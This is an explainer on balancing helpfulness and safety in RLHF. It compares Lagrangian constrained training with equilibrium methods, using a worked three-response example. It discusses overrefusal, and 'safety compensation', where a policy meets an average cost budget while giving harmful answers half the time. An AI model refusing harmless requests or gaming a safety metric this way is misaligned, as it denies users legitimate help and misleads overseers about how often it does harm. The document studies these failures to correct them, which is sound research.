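# Balancing helpfulness and safety in RLHF: equilibrium methods compared with Lagrangian constraints

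## The trade-off and what "equilibrium" means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to turn a language model, which by itself only continues text, into an assistant. People compare pairs of answers, a scoring model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and further training shifts the language model towards high-scoring answers.

Developers want an assistant to be both helpful and harmless, but these aims conflict on some requests, and training can then go wrong in either direction. The model may give an *unsafe answer*, which supplies harmful content such as instructions for a crime, or it may refuse a harmless request, which is called *overrefusal*. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes both errors in models trained at the AI company Anthropic. Many early models gave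 the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Testers could provoke harmful answers far more easily from models trained only for helpfulness. A harmless request and a harmful one can differ by only a few letters. *Equilibrate RLHF* (Tan, Jiang et al., 2025) gives the example of acetaminophen, an ordinary painkiller, and acetomorphine, which is heroin.

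The best-known approach maximises helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit. Some researchers instead look for an equilibrium, which in game theory is a situation where no participant can do better by changing only their own strategy.

### One prompt and three responses

Suppose a user asks how to get rid of a wasps' nest in the loft, and the model has only three possible responses. Before preference training, each has a probability of one third.

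| Response | Reward r | Cost c |
|---|---|---|
| A: quick, complete instructions that fill the house with toxic fumes | 2 | +1 |
| B: a slower method that is safe | 1 | −1 |
| C: a refusal | 0 | −1 |

The reward r is a *reward model*'s score for how helpful a response is. The cost c is a *cost model*'s score for how harmful it is, where positive values mean harmful and negative values mean safe. A is an unsafe answer, and C is an overrefusal because the request is harmless. The numbers are invented and small enough to work through by hand.

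### From comparisons to a trained model

Preference data consists of prompts, pairs of responses and a record of which response a rater chose. The standard way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between two rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, a difference of 1 gives 73 percent, and a difference of 2 gives 88 percent. Raters who judge only helpfulness would therefore choose A over B 73 percent of the time and A over C 88 percent. Fitting a reward model reverses this calculation by starting from the recorded choices and adjusting r to make them as probable as possible.

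A single score per response cannot represent cyclic preferences, where people prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) shows that a population can have cyclic preferences even when each person's preferences are consistent.

The next step trains the language model itself. In this setting it is a *policy*, written π: a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. The usual objective is

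maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the *reference policy*, the model before preference training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from π_ref. It is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses, and β sets how strongly it is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it learned from, and without the penalty the policy could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

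This objective has an exact solution, in which each response's probability is its reference probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the total is 1. With β = 1, the three responses have weights of 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the trained policy gives A 67 percent of the time, B 24 percent and C 9 percent. Average reward rises from 1.00 to 1.58, but average cost also rises, from −0.33 to +0.33, because training for helpfulness has doubled the frequency of the harmful answer, A. Always answering A would not be optimal, because its reward of 2 minus a penalty of 1.10 gives a total of 0.90, while the 67/24/9 mixture scores 1.31.

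A real model has far too many possible responses for anyone to compute this solution directly. Three algorithms approximate it:

- **Proximal policy optimisation (PPO)** samples responses and estimates an *advantage* for each, meaning how much better it scored than expected. It raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the others. A clipping rule removes the incentive to push the ratio of new to old probability outside a narrow band, from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, which keeps each step small. The expected score comes from an additional network, the value model.
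- **Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO)**, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the value model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. A group with one each of A, B and C has advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22. This saves memory, though the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt.
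- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)**, from Rafailov and colleagues, skips the separate reward model. The exact solution implies that r equals β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from another, so ordinary supervised learning on stored pairs can fit the policy directly. In the example, A's probability has doubled and B's has fallen to 0.73 of its old value. The logarithms of those ratios differ by 1, which is exactly r(A) − r(B).

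None of the three settles how much helpfulness is worth how much harm. Each optimises whatever preferences or scores the developer supplies.

### Why one preference label confuses two aims

If a developer asks raters only which response is better, some will judge usefulness and others danger. Suppose half judge by r and half by c. A and C then tie exactly, because the first half choose A 88 percent of the time and the second half choose C just as often. B beats A in only 57 percent of comparisons and beats C in only 62 percent. A reward model that fits these choices gives the harmful answer and the refusal almost the same score. A policy trained on this reward model with β = 1 produces A 30 percent of the time, B 42 percent and C 28 percent, so both errors remain nearly as common as before training.

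Bai and colleagues found that preference models trained mainly on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Models trained on a mixture of both datasets did reasonably well on each, and larger models did better on both. Part of the apparent conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness therefore comes from weaknesses in the preference model, which increasing its size can reduce.

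Asking about helpfulness and safety separately also helps the raters. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers ranked each pair of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and marked each response as safe or unsafe. Agreement between raters was 69.00 percent on helpfulness and 66.53 percent on safety, against 61.65 percent for a single overall preference. When researchers checked a tenth of the data, they approved at least 90 percent of the separate labels but fewer than 80 percent of the combined ones. This is a real improvement from a small change, but raters still disagreed about a third of the time, and the reward and cost models learn from those disagreements too. Separate labels also require someone to have split the objectives in advance, which isn't always possible, so *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats an unknown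 mixture of objectives as the more realistic case.

Even with two clean scores, the developer must decide how to combine them. Training the example on cost alone, with β = 1, cuts the harmful answer to 6 percent but leaves B and C at 47 percent each, because the cost model rates a safe answer and a refusal equally. Bai and colleagues explain their overcautious models in a similar way. A reply such as "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good harmlessness score, and it is easier to learn than helpfulness. Their raters had also picked the *more harmful* response in each pair, so the models learned what to avoid but little about what a good reply to a dangerous request looks like.

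### Pareto front, saddle point, Nash and Stackelberg

The *Pareto front* is the set of outcomes where neither helpfulness nor safety can rise without the other falling. Ignoring the KL penalty, always answering B gives a reward of 1 and a cost of −1, and always answering A gives a reward of 2 and a cost of +1. The front is the line between those points, which mixtures of A and B fill in. Always refusing (C) is not on the front because B is just as safe and more helpful. A count of refusals is therefore a poor measure of how safe a model is.

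One can also describe the front by maximizing the reward minus λ times the cost, where λ is the weight on harm. If the attainable outcomes form a convex set (one with no dents), every point on the front maximizes this difference for some λ. *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (2026) derives this for the trade-off between computing cost and error, which has the same geometry.

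The trade-off becomes a game when a second player chooses the penalty weight λ, here either 0 or 1. The policy picks a response to maximize r − λc, and its opponent picks λ to minimize it.

| Payoff to the policy | λ = 0 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

No single cell is stable. When λ is 0, the policy does best with A. The opponent then does better with λ = 1, which makes B the better response, and once the policy switches to B, the opponent does better with λ = 0 again. This cycle ends only if both players can choose something in between. When the policy gives A and B half the time each and λ is 0.5, the payoff is 1.5. The opponent can't lower it by changing λ, and the policy can't raise it by changing how often it gives each response.

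That pair of choices is a *saddle point*. With L for the payoff and stars for the two choices, the definition is

L(π, λ\*) ≤ L(π\*, λ\*) ≤ L(π\*, λ) for every other π and λ

A *Nash equilibrium* is more general. It allows any number of players, each with its own payoff, and requires only that no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. The two ideas coincide in a game between two players with exactly opposed interests.

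In a *Stackelberg* or leader-follower equilibrium, one player commits first and the other replies after seeing that choice. The order can greatly affect the payoffs. If the policy must commit to a single response first, its opponent picks the column that is worse for the policy, which can secure only 1. If the opponent commits to 0 or 1 first, the policy gets 2. When mixtures are allowed, the policy gets 1.5 in either order.

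### Who plays, and for what

The payoff table is constrained training in miniature. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, write the constrained problem as a saddle-point problem. With a cost budget of zero and the symbols used here, it is

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π: E[r] − λ · E[c] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

λ is the *Lagrange multiplier*. A saddle point exists if some policy stays strictly below the limit, as always answering B does, and if the policy can be any probability distribution. A neural network can't represent every distribution, and the problem is no longer convex when training adjusts the network's weights. Dai and colleagues use the same min-max form in Safe RLHF, with the signs reversed. In an experiment in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), the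 multiplier acted as an opponent during training, rising while the policy's cost exceeded the limit and falling once the cost had dropped below it.

Lagrangian training therefore also seeks an equilibrium, but its players and payoffs differ from those in the methods with "equilibrium" in their names.

| Players | Payoff | What equilibrium means |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and multiplier | Reward minus priced cost | The best reward that the cost budget allows |
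| Policy and policy | Probability that raters prefer one's answer | No rival policy wins more than half the time |
| Attacker and defender | Harm provoked or avoided, often with other terms | Neither gains by changing tactics alone |
| Two cooperating models | A shared or partly shared score | Neither can improve its own result alone |

Every entry in the last column depends on the payoff. A multiplier responds only to average cost, so the equilibrium in the small table meets a budget of zero even though half the answers are harmful, because A's cost of +1 and B's cost of −1 cancel. The policy-against-policy game of Munos and colleagues accounts for safety only if the raters' preferences do. If raters judge the three responses by helpfulness alone, A beats both alternatives, and without a KL penalty the only Nash equilibrium is to answer A every time.

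In attacker-defender games, one model writes prompts meant to draw out harmful answers and another responds to them. If the payoff depended only on harm, a defender that refused every prompt would never lose. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) includes both refusal and harmfulness in its core payoff and keeps the game zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) does not use a zero-sum game, partly to stop training from degenerating into gibberish.

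Cooperation removes the opposed interests, but two cooperating models can still be in equilibrium and perform badly. In WaltzRL, for instance, an answering model trains alongside a model that gives feedback on its drafts. If the feedback is useless, the answering model does no worse by ignoring it, and if the answering model ignores all feedback, improving the feedback doesn't help.

Methods within any of these groups can also differ in order of play. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates methods in which both sides move at the same time from those in which one leads. Its leader-follower examples include a method in which the language model leads and the reward model follows. A method's name is a poor guide to its group or order of play. Equilibrate RLHF, for example, adjusts training data and masks parts of the learning signal, and "equilibrate"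 in its name means only "balance".

Finally, an equilibrium is a point where training could settle, and proving that it has good properties does not show that training will reach it. *Chasing Moving Targets* proves that the defender answers safely at a Nash equilibrium, but states explicitly that it does not guarantee convergence to one. Even training that reaches an equilibrium may pass through unsafe policies on the way. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore requires every policy used during training to satisfy the safety limits, since people may evaluate or deploy the intermediate versions too.

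## Training with a safety constraint and a Lagrange multiplier

Safe RLHF brought constrained training to RLHF. Dai and colleagues took the idea from safe reinforcement learning, where an agent has to collect reward while keeping a cumulative cost below a threshold. Most later constrained methods change one part of the Safe RLHF procedure.

### Safe RLHF step by step

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model that gave harmful answers to 53 percent of their evaluation prompts. They put it through three rounds of data collection and training.

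In each round, the current model generated three to six responses to every prompt, and crowdworkers labeled the responses separately for helpfulness and safety. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to financial crime. From the second round on, researchers also tried to elicit unsafe responses from the latest model and added the prompts that succeeded to the prompt set.

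The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings with the Bradley-Terry formula. The cost model needs more than rankings, because comparisons alone do not show where safe ends and harmful begins: if every cost rose by 10, every comparison would come out the same. Dai and colleagues therefore treated each safety label as a comparison with an imaginary response whose cost is exactly zero, which gives

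P(y is harmful) = σ(c(y))

A cost of +1 then means a 73 percent chance that the response is harmful, and a cost of −3 means 5 percent. A budget of zero is meaningful because a cost of zero corresponds to a 50 percent chance of harm. Using the raw output of a safety classifier as the cost instead improved harmlessness far less. On test data, the cost model ranked between 74 and 76 percent of pairs correctly. It classified 96 percent of responses correctly in the first round but only about 85 percent in the next two, so roughly one in seven of its safety judgements in those rounds was wrong.

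Dai and colleagues first wrote the training problem with a constraint on each individual response: maximise E[r] while keeping c ≤ 0 for everything the policy might say. Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee that, so they settled for an average:

maximise E[r] subject to E[c] ≤ b

The budget b was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

The last step updates the policy and the multiplier in turn. The policy takes PPO steps on the combined score (r − λc) / (1 + λ), where the division stops the steps from growing as λ grows. The loss also includes some ordinary supervised training on the Alpaca dataset. Then the multiplier moves:

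ln λ_new = ln λ_old + α · λ_old · (average cost − b)

Here α is a learning rate, and the average cost is a moving average over recent responses. Updating the logarithm of λ keeps λ above zero. If λ is 1, α is 0.01 (both first-round values) and the average cost exceeds the budget by 2, λ rises by 2 percent. From λ = 0.5, the same excess would raise it by only 1 percent, so a multiplier that has fallen while responses were safe rises slowly when harmful responses return.

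Anyone who runs the method should know about one more detail. Dai and colleagues put half of the KL penalty into the reward and half into the cost, so the full training score is

(r − λc) / (1 + λ) − (β/2) · log(π/π_ref)

Multiplying the objective by 1 + λ gives the ordinary Lagrangian, except that the coefficient on the penalty for moving away from the reference policy is β(1 + λ)/2 instead of β. The coefficient therefore increases with λ, the weight on harm, whereas in the ordinary Lagrangian it is constant.

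After three rounds, crowdworkers flagged 2.45 percent of responses as harmful. Helpfulness, scored from pairwise comparisons using the Elo rating system from chess, also rose by 364 points when humans judged and by 245 when GPT-4 did. These figures measure the whole procedure, including the fresh labels and adversarial prompts, so we can't tell from them how much the multiplier contributed. The experiments covered only single-turn conversations with a 7-billion-parameter model, and Dai and colleagues recommend adding checks before and after the model's response.

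### The best policy for a given multiplier

If λ stays fixed, the constrained problem looks just like ordinary preference training with r − λc in place of r. The exact solution carries over:

π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y)) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. All that remains is to find the λ at which this policy just meets the budget.

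In the wasps' nest example, with β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, the three responses have weights of e^(2−λ) for A (toxic fumes), e^(1+λ) for B (the safe method) and e^λ for C (the refusal). A costs +1 and the others cost −1, so an average cost of zero requires A to have exactly half the probability:

e^(2−λ) = e^(1+λ) + e^λ

Dividing both sides by e^λ gives e^(2−2λ) = e + 1, so λ\* = 1 − ½ ln(e + 1) ≈ 0.343. The table shows the policy for this multiplier next to the policies for other multipliers.

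| λ | A | B | C | Mean cost | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 24% | 9% | +0.33 | 1.58 |
| 0.343 | 50% | 37% | 13% | 0 | 1.37 |
| 1 | 21% | 58% | 21% | −0.58 | 1.00 |
| 1.82 | 5% | 69% | 26% | −0.90 | 0.79 |

Each row shows the best policy for its budget. The multiplier also gives the rate at which tightening that budget lowers the best attainable value of reward minus KL penalty. For example, tightening a budget of zero by 0.01 lowers this value by about 0.0034.

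Refusals become more common in every row. B and C have the same cost, so λ multiplies both weights by the same factor and B stays e times as likely as C. They differ only in reward, and β controls how much that difference affects their probabilities. With β = 0.1, the value in Safe RLHF, B would be about 22,000 times as likely as C, and λ\* would be 0.5, as at the saddle point of the game without a KL penalty. Some of the overrefusal in a constrained policy can therefore come from the KL penalty, and a smaller β reduces it without changing the safety budget.

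### Seven fixed weights

To test whether the multiplier needs to change during training, Dai and colleagues also trained policies on r − νc with the weight ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. They used GPT-4 to compare each policy with the original Alpaca-7B. The two lowest weights and the three highest improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better but still did worse than Safe RLHF. They conclude that adjusting the weight during training works better than any fixed weight.

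The closed-form solution casts doubt on the general version of that claim. In the example, a developer who fixed the weight at 0.343 from the start would get the same policy as one who reached that value by updating the multiplier. In theory, the right fixed weight can reach any outcome that a moving λ can. Real training only approximates the theory, so the path λ takes could still matter, but a grid that jumps from 0.5 to 1 and from 2 to 5 could also have missed the best value.

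Later evidence favours the second explanation. In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) calculated λ before training, kept it fixed and compared the results with the first-round Safe RLHF model. GPT-4 Turbo judged their fixed-λ models the safest of those compared at any given level of helpfulness. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fixing λ, because Huang and colleagues trained with DPO and Dai and colleagues with PPO, but it does show that a fixed λ can work well if it is chosen well.

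The multiplier clearly avoids the grid search for a fixed weight, which took seven training runs. A budget of zero on a calibrated cost scale can be interpreted before training starts, but someone has to train a model with a weight of 2 to find out what that weight does.

### What an average leaves out

Like the saddle point of the two-player game, the policy at λ\* meets its budget exactly while half of its answers are harmful.

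Overcautious answers can make this worse. Suppose the cost model scored the refusal at −5 instead of −1. Two-thirds of the answers from the policy trained for helpfulness alone are harmful, but its average cost would then be −0.03, because a few refusals with very low costs would offset all the harmful answers. The policy would meet the budget with λ at zero, so constrained training would leave it unchanged.

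Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, and looked for it in practice. They started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, even though nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint did not make it safer.

They also scored the publicly released Safe RLHF model. Its average cost was −12.50, far below zero, yet 9 percent of its responses still had a positive cost. GPT-4 rated only 51 percent of the model's responses safe on a test set that included prompts from other sources. Even an average cost far below the limit is therefore weak evidence about how often a model does harm.

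### Limits on individual responses

One remedy is to tighten the budget, as Dai and colleagues did when they moved to −3. In the example, a budget of −0.90 cuts the harmful answer to 5 percent. But the right number depends on how far below zero the cost model's scores can go, and a model can meet almost any average by learning to produce refusals with very low cost scores. Other researchers have changed the constraint itself.

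Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address sampling error: an average measured on a limited number of responses can fall below the limit by luck. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside before training. During training it uses a deliberately pessimistic constraint, the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation. It then tests the finished model on the prompts it set aside and computes an upper bound on the true average:

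upper bound = sample mean + t · s / √m

Here s is the standard deviation of the costs, m is the number of test responses, and t comes from Student's t-distribution at the chosen confidence level. If the bound exceeds the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model, and the developer can use the earlier one. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the chance of returning a model that breaks the limit stays below a level the developer picks. They also report better helpfulness and harmlessness than earlier methods on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters.

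The guarantee still applies to the average cost. With 1,000 test responses and 95 percent confidence, the margin in the wasps' nest example is about 0.05. A policy that gave the harmful answer 47 percent of the time would have an average cost of −0.06 and would typically pass.

The cost model's scale is also a problem, because Chittepu and colleagues train the model on comparisons alone, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues used, and comparisons don't determine where zero lies. This makes it hard to translate a certified average cost below zero into a rate of harm. For a developer with a well-calibrated cost model, though, the test on fresh prompts takes little compute and would improve any of the methods here.

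Peng and colleagues propose Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), which replaces the cost c with max(c, 0), so a safe response counts as zero however safe it is and can't offset a harmful one. In each training batch, RePO trains the policy on reward alone for safe responses and on reward minus λ times cost for unsafe ones. The average rectified cost is never negative, so λ can only rise, and Peng and colleagues cap it to keep it from growing too large. They note that because λ can only rise, it is a growing penalty rather than a true Lagrange multiplier.

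In the example, no finite λ removes A, because the KL penalty always leaves it some probability. With β = 1, the rectified penalty must reach about 5.3 to reduce A's probability to 1 percent. The cap therefore determines how much harm remains, and a developer has to set it as carefully as a fixed weight.

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO, a DPO-based method that also uses an average constraint. "Safe by cost model" is the share of responses with a cost of zero or less, and the reward change is relative to the starting model.

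| Starting model and method | Reward change | Mean cost | Safe by cost model | Safe by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, untrained | – | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 81% | 60% |
| RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama3.2-3B, supervised training only | – | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
| Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 54% | 25% |
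| RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

RePO has the highest share of safe responses on both models and by both judges. The cost-model column somewhat overstates its safety because the same cost model was used to train it, so the GPT-4 figures are a better guide. For Alpaca-7B, the Safe RLHF and SACPO models were public releases, so differences in their training could account for part of the gap. On Llama3.2-3B, Peng and colleagues trained all three methods themselves, and RePO's lead over Safe RLHF is slightly larger (23 percentage points as judged by GPT-4, compared with 21 on Alpaca-7B).

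A third option limits how often harm occurs. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) study supervised fine-tuning, where teaching a model a new task can damage its existing safety training. They measure the damage on a fixed set of safe example answers. For each answer, Δ is the increase in the model's loss, so a positive Δ means the model has become less likely to give that answer. Their *chance constraint* allows Δ to exceed a threshold τ on at most a share α of the examples. They also prove that a limit on average damage still allows much larger damage on some examples. If the limit on the average is 0.1, for instance, Δ can still exceed 1 on 9 percent of the examples.

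A count of violations jumps from one value to the next and gives training no slope to follow, so Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a ramp that is never smaller than the count:

average of max(1 + 10(Δ − τ), 0) ≤ α

At every step, the algorithm checks whether the ordinary update would break this limit and, if so, makes the smallest correction that prevents it. With the paper's settings of τ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the ramp simplifies to max(10Δ, 0), and the constraint limits the average damage to 0.005, counting improvements as zero. Peng and colleagues apply the same rectification to costs. Although the two methods start from different places, both work by removing the credit for being extra safe.

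Entesari and Fazlyab tested the constraint by making half of the fine-tuning data harmful. They then gave each model 700 held-out harmful prompts and counted the responses that a moderation model considered likely to be harmful. These are the results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learning school mathematics:

| Model | Harmful responses | Accuracy on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning on the task | 35% | 17% |
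| No protection | 64% | 63% |
| SafeLoRA, a repair applied after training | 36% | 14% |
| Chance constraint | 36% | 27% |

The constraint preserved the model's safety and allowed some learning, but eliminated most of the accuracy that unprotected training achieved. The loss was small on two easier classification tasks.

The limit is relative to the starting model, so it also preserves that model's faults. A Llama model that already gave harmful responses to 79 percent of the prompts stayed at 78 to 79 percent under the constraint. The correction also roughly doubles the time per training step. These results don't test RLHF, because the safety examples are fixed. Entesari and Fazlyab leave for future work a version that scores the model's own responses.

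*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that going further and constraining every response would make training brittle, because it would depend on the single worst violation. It therefore applies its own fixed, rectified penalty to the average cost, so the half-harmful policy in the example would incur no penalty. The objection is a good one against a strict limit on every response, especially with a cost model that misjudges one response in seven, because one wrongly scored answer could dominate an update. It is weaker against RePO, which averages the violations and caps the penalty, or against a chance constraint, which tolerates a set share of failures.

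Stricter limits also reduce helpfulness. In the example, capping harmful answers at 5 percent raises the refusal rate from 13 to 26 percent and lowers the average reward to 0.79, below the untrained model's 1.00. Peng and colleagues found no such loss on their reward model, but their main results don't include refusals of harmless requests, so overrefusal could still have increased.

### Cheaper ways to find the same policy

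Safe RLHF takes a lot of compute because it trains a reward model, a cost model and a policy, and PPO needs further networks to estimate expected reward and cost. Several researchers have looked for ways to reach the same constrained optimum with DPO.

*Constrained DPO* is the most literal translation of the Lagrange multiplier method. As Huang and colleagues describe it, the algorithm picks a λ, trains a policy to completion on r − λc, measures the average cost and adjusts λ by α times that cost before starting again. In the example, with α = 1, λ goes from 0 to 0.330 and then to 0.343, which is correct to three decimal places. But each step requires training a new language model. Huang and colleagues also object that the update does not stop λ from falling below zero. This can happen when the policy is safer than the budget requires, and a negative λ would then reward the policy for harm.

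Their own one-shot method avoids the repeated training. Substituting the best policy for each λ back into the Lagrangian leaves a function of λ alone, the *dual function*. For a budget of zero it is

D(λ) = β · E_x[ ln E_{y∼π_ref}[ exp((r − λc) / β) ] ]

The inner average uses responses from the *reference* policy, so anyone with a stored set of scored responses can compute D without training anything. D is convex, so any local minimum is also the global minimum, and its slope at any λ is minus the average cost of the policy for that λ. D is therefore lowest where the average cost is zero. In the example, D is 1.31 at λ = 0, 1.25 at λ = 0.343 and 1.45 at λ = 1.

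Once the minimum is known, only one training run remains. Huang and colleagues sample pairs of responses, randomly label one response in each pair as preferred using the Bradley-Terry probabilities for r − λ\*c, and run DPO on the labeled pairs.

They tested the method on Alpaca-7B with 1,000 prompts and 128 responses to each. They calculated λ for eight safety targets and predicted how much safer the trained model would be, and the measured improvements matched the predictions well. The number of prompts mattered less than the number of responses. About 600 prompts were enough for a stable λ, but with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt the calculation overestimated λ, especially for strict targets. A strict target depends on safe and helpful responses that the reference policy may rarely produce, so a small sample can miss them.

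Huang and colleagues define the constraint as an improvement over the reference policy, whereas Dai and colleagues use an absolute limit. Any constant added to all the costs for a prompt then cancels out, so the developer doesn't need to know where zero lies on the cost scale. But the developer does need to know how safe the reference policy is to tell from the target how safe the final model should be. A variant for developers without score models first trains one policy on the helpfulness labels and another on the safety labels, then uses their log-probabilities in place of r and c. It performed slightly worse because those log-probabilities are imperfect scores.

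Stepwise alignment, the idea behind SACPO, uses another property of the closed-form policy. The exponential splits into two factors:

exp((r − λc) / β) = exp(r / β) · exp(−λc / β)

A developer can therefore train for helpfulness first, then use the result as the reference policy when training for safety with a KL strength of β/λ. Each stage is plain DPO. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) also extends the problem to several safety functions, each with its own threshold, which would suit a developer who wants separate limits on, for example, privacy violations and dangerous advice. The weakness is that the developer has to choose λ. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* points out that the theoretical guarantees for stepwise alignment depend on how far the chosen λ is from the best one, and that this gap has no upper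 limit.

The primal-dual DPO method in that paper keeps the two stages but updates λ. The difficulty it has to overcome is that DPO needs preferences based on r − λc, while raters supply preferences based on r and on c separately. The solution is to rearrange the closed-form policy so that it gives the cost:

c = (1/λ) · (r − β log(π/π_ref) − β log Z)

Comparing two responses to the same prompt cancels Z, as in ordinary DPO. A model already trained with DPO on helpfulness data provides the difference in r. The remaining terms in the formula come from the policy being trained, so it can be trained directly on the raters' harm comparisons.

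The example confirms this. At λ\*, the policy gives A 50 percent of the time and B 37 percent, each from a starting probability of one third. The logarithms of their ratios of final to starting probability differ by 0.313, and their rewards differ by 1. The formula gives (1 − 0.313) / 0.343 = 2, which matches the difference between A's cost of +1 and B's of −1. Because the formula divides by λ, the method needs a multiplier above zero.

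The algorithm repeats the safety stage as λ changes, so it still involves more training than the one-shot method. It uses less memory than Safe RLHF, constrained DPO and the one-shot method because it needs two trained models instead of three. A developer who has a model tuned for helpfulness may already have one of the two.

| Method | Where λ comes from | What has to be trained |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Updates during PPO training | Reward model, cost model, policy |
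| Constrained DPO | Updates between complete training runs | Reward model, cost model, policy (repeatedly) |
| One-shot | A calculation on stored responses | Reward model, cost model, policy (once) |
| Stepwise | The developer's choice | Helpful policy, then final policy |
| Primal-dual DPO | Updates between safety stages | Helpful policy, then final policy (repeatedly) |

In the reported experiments, primal-dual DPO beat basic SACPO and roughly matched an improved version of SACPO that has no theoretical guarantee, both on the main safety dataset and on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. Primal-dual DPO also has proven limits on how far its final policy can fall short of the best reward and exceed the budget. With a fixed dataset, those limits depend on how well the preference data covers the possible responses. A version that collects new comparisons during training removes that dependence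 but requires more labels from raters while the model trains.

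## How constrained training becomes unstable, and how it is repaired

For three responses, a few lines of algebra give λ\*, the multiplier at which the best policy just meets the budget. With a real model, we have to look for λ\* by measuring the average cost and adjusting λ, and λ may never settle. In some runs, one checkpoint gives harmful answers and a later one refuses too much. In others, λ climbs steadily while the model's behaviour barely changes.

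Three separate faults produce these curves. Developers need to tell them apart, because a repair for one can make another worse.

| Cause | What the training curves look like | Main repairs |
|---|---|---|
| The multiplier's step is too large | λ and the average cost jump to the other side of their targets at almost every update | A smaller step, or an added quadratic penalty |
| Policy and multiplier circle each other | Long, smooth waves, with λ peaking as the cost falls back through the budget | Optimistic updates, PID control, or a smaller step |
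| The signal is distorted | λ climbs, or drops to zero, while independently measured harm hardly moves | Separate normalisation of reward and cost; recalibrated scores |

### A multiplier step that is too large

Suppose that in the wasps' nest example, with β = 1 and a budget of zero, training could jump straight to the best policy after every change in λ. Constrained DPO comes close to this, because it trains a policy to completion for each λ. The only setting left is the step size α in the update

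λ_new = max(0, λ + α · average cost)

| Update | λ with α = 0.5 | Mean cost | λ with α = 3 | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | +0.33 | 0 | +0.33 |
| 1 | 0.17 | +0.18 | 0.99 | −0.57 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +0.09 | 0 | +0.33 |
| 3 | 0.30 | +0.05 | 0.99 | −0.57 |

With the smaller step, λ approaches λ\* = 0.343. With the larger one, the policy alternates forever between giving the toxic answer 67 percent of the time and giving it 21 percent of the time.

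The largest safe step depends on how strongly the average cost reacts to λ. Differentiating the closed-form policy gives

dE[c] / dλ = −Var(c) / β

where Var(c) is the variance of the cost among the policy's answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Near λ\*, each update therefore multiplies the error λ − λ\* by

1 − α · Var(c) / β

The error shrinks only if this factor is between −1 and 1, so α must be below 2β/Var(c). At λ\*, half the answers have a cost of +1 and half have a cost of −1, so the variance is 1 and the limit on α is 2. A step size of 0.5 halves the error at each update, while a step size of 3 would double it and flip its sign. The swings would then keep growing if λ were not prevented from falling below 0.

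A smaller β reduces refusals at the same safety budget, but it also lowers this limit. Reducing β from 1 to 0.1, the value used in Safe RLHF, cuts the largest safe step in the example from 2 to 0.2. The limit is even more sensitive to the scale of the cost model. Multiplying every cost by 10 would divide λ\* by 10 and the limit by 100. A step size that worked with one cost model can therefore fail with another that ranks all answers in the same order.

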